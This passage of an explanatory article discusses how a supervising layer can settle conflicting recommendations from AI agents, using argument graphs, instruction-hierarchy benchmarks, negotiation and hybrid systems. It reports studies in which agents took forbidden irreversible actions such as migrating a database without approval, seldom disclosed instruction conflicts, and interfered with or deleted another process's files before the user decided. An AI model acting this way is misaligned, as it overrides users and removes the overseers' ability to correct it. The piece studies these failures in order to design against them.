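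Stopping the comparisons early is riskier than stopping the solver early, because a missing attack can produce a confident but wrong verdict. For example, the layer might miss D's attack on C and keep the server up. The layer can still safely skip some comparisons. It can rely on an accepted argument once it has compared that argument, and every argument used in its defence, with all the others, because attacks between the remaining arguments cannot overturn the verdict. If security outranks operations, A's defence consists of A and D, so the layer needs only five of the six comparisons and can isolate the server without comparing B with C.

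## Applying the rules with a program, a language model or a person

So far, a program has computed every verdict. A company could instead write the priority ordering into a prompt and let a language model decide, or send each conflict to a person. A program applies the rules the same way every time, but it needs arguments and attacks as input. A language model can work directly from the agents' messages. A person can notice that a rule doesn't fit the case and can be held responsible for the decision, but is much slower than either.

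*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) divides the task of obeying ranked instructions into three stages: finding the instructions that apply, working out which of them prevail, and producing a response that follows only those. Language models make mistakes at the second stage even when the ranking is in the prompt, whereas a program that runs a formal method makes none if its input is correct.

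### Language models with a stated ranking

*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces ManyIH-Bench, a set of 853 tasks in which instructions carry numbered privilege levels and the prompt explains that the lower number takes priority. About half are short programming problems with 12 style instructions, each at its own level. In one problem, the level 1 instruction is to include a particular software licence, the level 2 instruction is to include a different one, and the level 10 instruction is to include none. The other half come from 46 real agents and have up to seven levels. A reply passes only if it follows every prevailing instruction, and code for the programming problems must also work.

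Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the first ten models, passing 42.7% of the tasks, and it kept the lead when Zhang and colleagues added three newer models. On the programming half, the older GPT-5.4 passed 60.9%, more than GPT-5.5 (53.9%), GPT-5.6 Sol (52.5%) or Claude Opus 5 (50.4%). Stronger models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what the best models can do now, although newer models did not always do better in this test.

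The scoring also understates how reliably the models follow instructions. Each programming task has six prevailing style instructions, and GPT-5.4 followed all six in 67.9% of tasks. If its errors were independent, it followed each one about 94% of the time. In the other half, a reviewer found that only 81 of 100 sampled checks faithfully tested the intended instruction, so even a model that followed every instruction would probably lose some points.

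Going from no conflicts to about ten still lowered accuracy by 7 to 24 points, depending on the model, even though six instructions prevailed in every version. Zhang and colleagues also shifted the privilege numbers by up to 3 without changing their order. This should not have affected the results, yet GPT-5.4 switched between passing and failing on 16.4% of programming tasks. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs. But a program that sorts the numbers would return the same ranking every time, whereas a model might change its decision on the payment server because someone renumbered the rules.

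Language models can make errors even with only two ranks. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 14 open-weight models in *Position, Role or Label?*, and none followed the declared order of two ranks in at least 95% of usable replies. Qwen3.5-27B followed it in 98.5% of the replies that chose a side, but in only 87.1% when replies that acted on neither instruction were counted as failures. The lower figure is more relevant to a supervising layer, because inaction favors B.

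When the prompt didn't rank two conflicting instructions, its layout had a large effect on which one the model followed. Models followed the first instruction 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model, when both were in the same message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. A layer that pastes all the recommendations into one message may therefore favor whichever agent it lists first.

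Training can reduce these errors. OpenAI trained an internal version of GPT-5 Mini on conflicts between instructions of different rank, using programs to check whether each reply obeyed the higher-ranked instruction. The trained model also did better on new and adversarial tests, without refusing too often.

### When a model obeys a bad rule

Following rules more often is an improvement only if the rules are good. Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, studied conflicts between an agent's stored memory of its user's preferences and its skill files, where developers write standard procedures. In one scenario, the memory records that the user always deploys software to an old address, but the skill file requires a new one. Pandey tested three open-weight models on 52 such scenarios, with 1,383 completed runs in total.

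At first, nothing in the prompt ranked the two sources. In conflicts about facts and procedures, moving the skill file closer to the task made all three models follow it more often, by 6 to 28 percentage points. In conflicts about format, the same move made two models follow it less often and made no difference in the third.

Pandey then added a rule that the skill file takes "absolute and total precedence" in any contradiction. The two stronger models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-20B, followed the skill file in 83% to 100% of decided cases, depending on the type of conflict. The small Llama-3.1-8B followed it in only 41% of factual conflicts and 36% of procedural ones. Both figures were lower than without the rule, though the drops may be due to chance.

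The rule had its most striking effect when the memory forbade an irreversible action that the skill file required, such as migrating a database without the user's approval. GPT-OSS-20B refused in 72% of these cases without the rule, but carried out the forbidden action in 90% with it.

Pandey reads this as a warning, which seems right, but the main fault is in the rule. It covered every contradiction, so obeying it meant taking the forbidden action, and a program would have done so every time. Whoever wrote the rule may have been thinking of server addresses and report formats. The model's caution had been making up for the missing exception, but a company can't rely on that caution, because Llama-3.3-70B took the forbidden action in 97% of cases without any rule.

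A priority should cover only the kinds of conflict its author had in mind, and prohibitions on irreversible actions should have their own high rank. A rule that the security handbook always overrides notes from operations would settle the dispute between A and B, but it would also override an operations note that forbids wiping the payment server's disk without approval. Before adopting such a rule, the company can rerun past disputes with and without it and have a person read every verdict that changes.

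The models also rarely mentioned the conflict. In 89% of all runs, they disclosed nothing about it, and when they acted by calling a tool, 98.8% of the calls came with no text. The 89% figure may be slightly too high, because Pandey identified disclosures by their wording and could have missed some. The precedence rule seems to have made matters worse. GPT-OSS-20B stopped to ask the user in 31 of 155 runs without the rule and 11 of 156 with it. Laddha and colleagues also found that when replies chose between two instructions, at most 2.9% flagged the conflict or hedged. A company that lets a model decide should at least make "conflicting instructions" a required field in every tool call.

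### Negotiation, mediation and a fixed procedure

Another approach is to have the agents work out a compromise. Poudel and colleagues compared three ways of doing this in their power grid, with agents that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In negotiation, the cost agent and the reserve agent exchanged offers directly. In mediation, a third agent collected their proposals and suggested compromises. In the procedural version, a program replaced the mediator and computed a weighted average of the proposals, repeating this for up to ten rounds. It set each agent's weight as follows:

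weight = (distance from the agent's first proposal to the last average) ÷ (distance from its current proposal to the last average)

An agent that starts 10 units from the average and moves to within 5 gets a weight of 2. This rewards compromise but could also reward exaggeration, since an agent that opens with an extreme demand gets a higher weight for ending at the same place. The agents in the study had instructions to open with their true optimum, which agents from competing vendors might not do.

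The table shows how well each agent met its own goal, averaged over 20 trials, on a scale from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible).

| Method | Cost agent | Reserve agent |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average of first proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediation | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Negotiation tended to reach outcomes that neither agent could improve on without making the other worse off, but its results varied the most from trial to trial. Poudel and colleagues conclude that more structure makes outcomes more consistent and fairer but somewhat less efficient. The averages only weakly support the fairness claim, because the gap between the agents was widest under mediation.

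All 20 trials repeated the same dispute over a single hour, so the results may not hold for other conflicts. The scores also measure only how well each outcome met the agents' goals. If the grid operator cared more about emergency reserves than cost, a fair compromise could still be the wrong decision. These methods suit resource conflicts in which both goals are legitimate and neither outranks the other.

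### Weighted graphs and hybrid systems

Hybrid systems have language models write the arguments and judge how strong each one is, and then have a program compute the verdict. They usually use a weighted argument graph, in which arguments can support as well as attack one another and each has a base score from 0 to 1. In a common method called DF-QuAD, the program first combines the strengths v₁, v₂, … of an argument's attackers into one number:

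T = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…

It combines the supporters' strengths into S in the same way. If S is larger than T, an argument with base score b gets the strength b + (1 − b)(S − T). Otherwise, its strength is b − b(T − S).

For the payment server, let the claim "isolate the server" start at 0.5, with A supporting it and B attacking it. Suppose a model gives A a base score of 0.8, B 0.6, C 0.9 and D 0.95. The program works inwards from D:

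1. C falls to 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.045, because D attacks it.
2. A falls only slightly, to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.045 = 0.764.
3. The claim rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.764 − 0.6) = 0.582.

The result is above 0.5, so the layer isolates the server. If the operations agent hides D, A falls to 0.08 and the claim falls to 0.24, so the server stays up.

This method almost always produces a verdict, which is also its main weakness. If the model had given B a score of 0.8, the claim would have ended at 0.482 and the server would have stayed up. The scores then serve as a priority ordering that no one at the company approved. Repetition can also change the verdict. If the operations agent submits B in three wordings, each scored 0.6, their combined strength is 0.936 and the claim falls to 0.414.

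*Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2026) describes a system that would catch most such repetition. The system, first released in October 2025, checks claims about future events. Each agent builds its own tree of arguments for and against a claim. A program then merges arguments that have similar meanings and play the same role, combines their base scores, and runs DF-QuAD on the result.

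Merging had mixed effects. In one test, Llama-3 was correct on 75% of the claims and Gemma on 57%, while their merged graph was correct on 76% or 78%, depending on how the program combined the scores. In another test, with larger trees, Llama-3 scored 63% and Mixtral 56%, but the merged graph scored only 43%. Adding a third agent often helped, but the result did not always beat the best agent in the group. Access to news articles sometimes helped more than merging, and raised Gemma-2 from 68% to 81% on one dataset. Gorur and colleagues chose these old, small models because their training data ended before the events took place. They did not compare the system with a simple vote.

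### Hybrids compared with voting and debate

Han and colleagues did make that comparison, on 2,186 questions about the outcomes of real debates, such as which side persuaded more of the audience or which party won a Supreme Court case. In their hybrid, a language model writes arguments from each speaker's point of view and scores them. A separate decision model, which returns a probability instead of text, supplies the claim's base score.

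| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Hybrid: program computes the verdict | 78.4% |
| Decision model alone | 77.0% |
| Majority vote of five answers from one model | 76.4% |
| Model judges the same arguments, links and scores | 75.1% |
| Model answers directly | 74.4% |
| Model judges the argument texts only | 73.9% |
| Count of speakers' arguments for and against | 71.8% |
| ArgLLM, an earlier hybrid | 64.6% |

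The program did better than a model that received the same graph and scores, which is fairly good evidence for leaving the final computation to a program. But the hybrid answered only 31 more of the 2,186 questions correctly than the decision model alone, and much of its accuracy came from that model. When Han and colleagues replaced the model's probability with a neutral 0.5, accuracy fell to 74.8%, below the majority vote. When the decision model was at least 80% confident, adding the arguments corrected 25 of its errors but introduced 33 new ones. A layer might therefore do better to use the hybrid only when a direct answer is uncertain. These figures measure how well a method predicts what judges and audiences decided, which may differ from how well it would choose the best action.

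They also tested skipping the formal method when it excludes no evidence. In all six fact-checking settings, this scored 0.2 to 3.1 points higher than a model that simply read the evidence. On one of the three datasets, using the formal method for every question worked even better.

Debate between models is a more popular alternative, but much of its benefit seems to come from asking several models. *Debate or Vote* (2025) found that on seven benchmarks, a majority vote before any debate was about as accurate as the answer after it. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) shows mathematically that both voting and debate can lose information compared with pooling all the agents' private evidence. For example, neither takes D into account if the operations agent keeps it secret. A debate may also give a persuasive agent more opportunity to deceive the judge.

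In a hybrid, it is still useful to have several models vote on a narrow question, such as whether C attacks A. For most companies, it is probably best to have models extract the arguments, a program compute the verdict, and people write the priorities and decide the cases that the priorities don't settle.

### What to do with an undecided verdict

If the company has not ranked security against service, the grounded extension leaves A and B undecided. The layer can then search for more evidence, combine the recommendations, apply a safe default or refer the decision to a person.

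More evidence helps only if the layer could obtain a fact that would change the verdict. The layer can check whether a possible fact would do so by adding it to the graph as a hypothetical argument and recomputing. Testing the sensor again would not change the verdict, because D has already settled that question. Checking the server's login records might. If they show that routine staff work caused the alert, this new argument attacks A, and B enters the grounded extension. If they show an intruder, the case for A is stronger but B still attacks it, so the company still needs a priority.

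The server can't be isolated and stay in service, but the goals behind the two recommendations may be compatible. The layer could move payments to a standby server and isolate the original. Neither agent recommended this, so the layer has to treat it as a new recommendation and check it for conflicts. The agents can help by raising objections, for instance that the standby has the same security flaw.

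When one source forbids an irreversible action and another requires it, Pandey considers the prohibition the safer default, because an agent can usually still act later. That works for wiping a disk, but on the payment server both options can do lasting harm, so the company should compare their likely costs to choose a default that applies until a person can decide. Suppose isolating the server for ten minutes loses $20,000 in sales, and leaving an intruder connected for that time would cost $2 million. Isolation is then the cheaper default if the chance of an intruder is above 1%. The estimate will be rough, but the company can make it calmly before an incident.

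Asking a person works only if the agents wait for the answer. *ClashBench* (2026) tested agents that needed a resource another process was already using. In 65.6% of the runs where the agent reported the conflict to its user, it interfered with the other process before the user decided. It stopped to wait in only 19.4% of them. In one run, an agent treated the other process's files as clutter, deleted them and installed its own.

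The layer should therefore hold the credentials for isolating the server, so that no agent can do so alone. Agents seem to respond fairly well to being blocked. *One Skill Too Many* (2026) studied coding agents with two overlapping skill files. When a program blocked an agent's first attempt to open the wrong file, the agent switched to the other in 96% of 179 cases.

### The record and how to contest a decision

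To detect conflicts, *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) proposes that agents declare what each action reads and changes, what it assumes, which versions of other work it depends on and how to handle a conflict. The person on duty needs something shorter. A program should generate it from the graph, since models so rarely mention conflicts. For the payment server, it might look like this:

- **Decision:** isolate the payment server or keep it in service, by 14:20.
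- **Until then:** the server is isolated, under the default for alerts from working sensors.
- **For isolation:** an intrusion alert fired at 14:02 (link to the alert).
- **For service:** peak hour lasts until 15:00 (link to the sales forecast).
- **Already settled:** the sensor works, because engineers repaired it after the fault report (links to both records).
- **Why the verdict is open:** no priority covers security against service at peak hour.
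- **What could settle it:** login records that explain the alert.

The person should record both the decision and the reason for it. If the reason would apply to other cases, whoever owns the priority ordering can consider making it a rule, so that the same question doesn't come up at every alarm. A single decision made under pressure should not automatically become a rule.

People who disagree with a verdict, such as the operations department, an agent's vendor or a customer whose payment failed, also need a way to challenge it. The company should tell those affected which recommendation lost and why, and name someone with the authority to change the result. A formal record lets them object to a particular fact, attack, priority or score. The keeper of the maintenance log can check a disputed repair, but only the owner of the priority ordering can change a rank. After a correction, the program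 recomputes the verdict.

The same test works on weighted graphs. In one of Han and colleagues' debates, the claim that one side had persuaded more of the audience ended with a strength of 0.526, just above the threshold. Without the effect of two rebuttals, its strength would have been 0.492, reversing the verdict, so anyone contesting the verdict should start with those rebuttals. When a language model decides directly, an objector has no such step to examine. Asking the model again may produce a different answer, but the change could be unrelated to the objection.

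If the company can undo an action, such as isolating a server, the layer can act on its verdict immediately and allow objections afterward. Before an irreversible action, such as wiping a disk, it should announce the verdict and allow time for objections.
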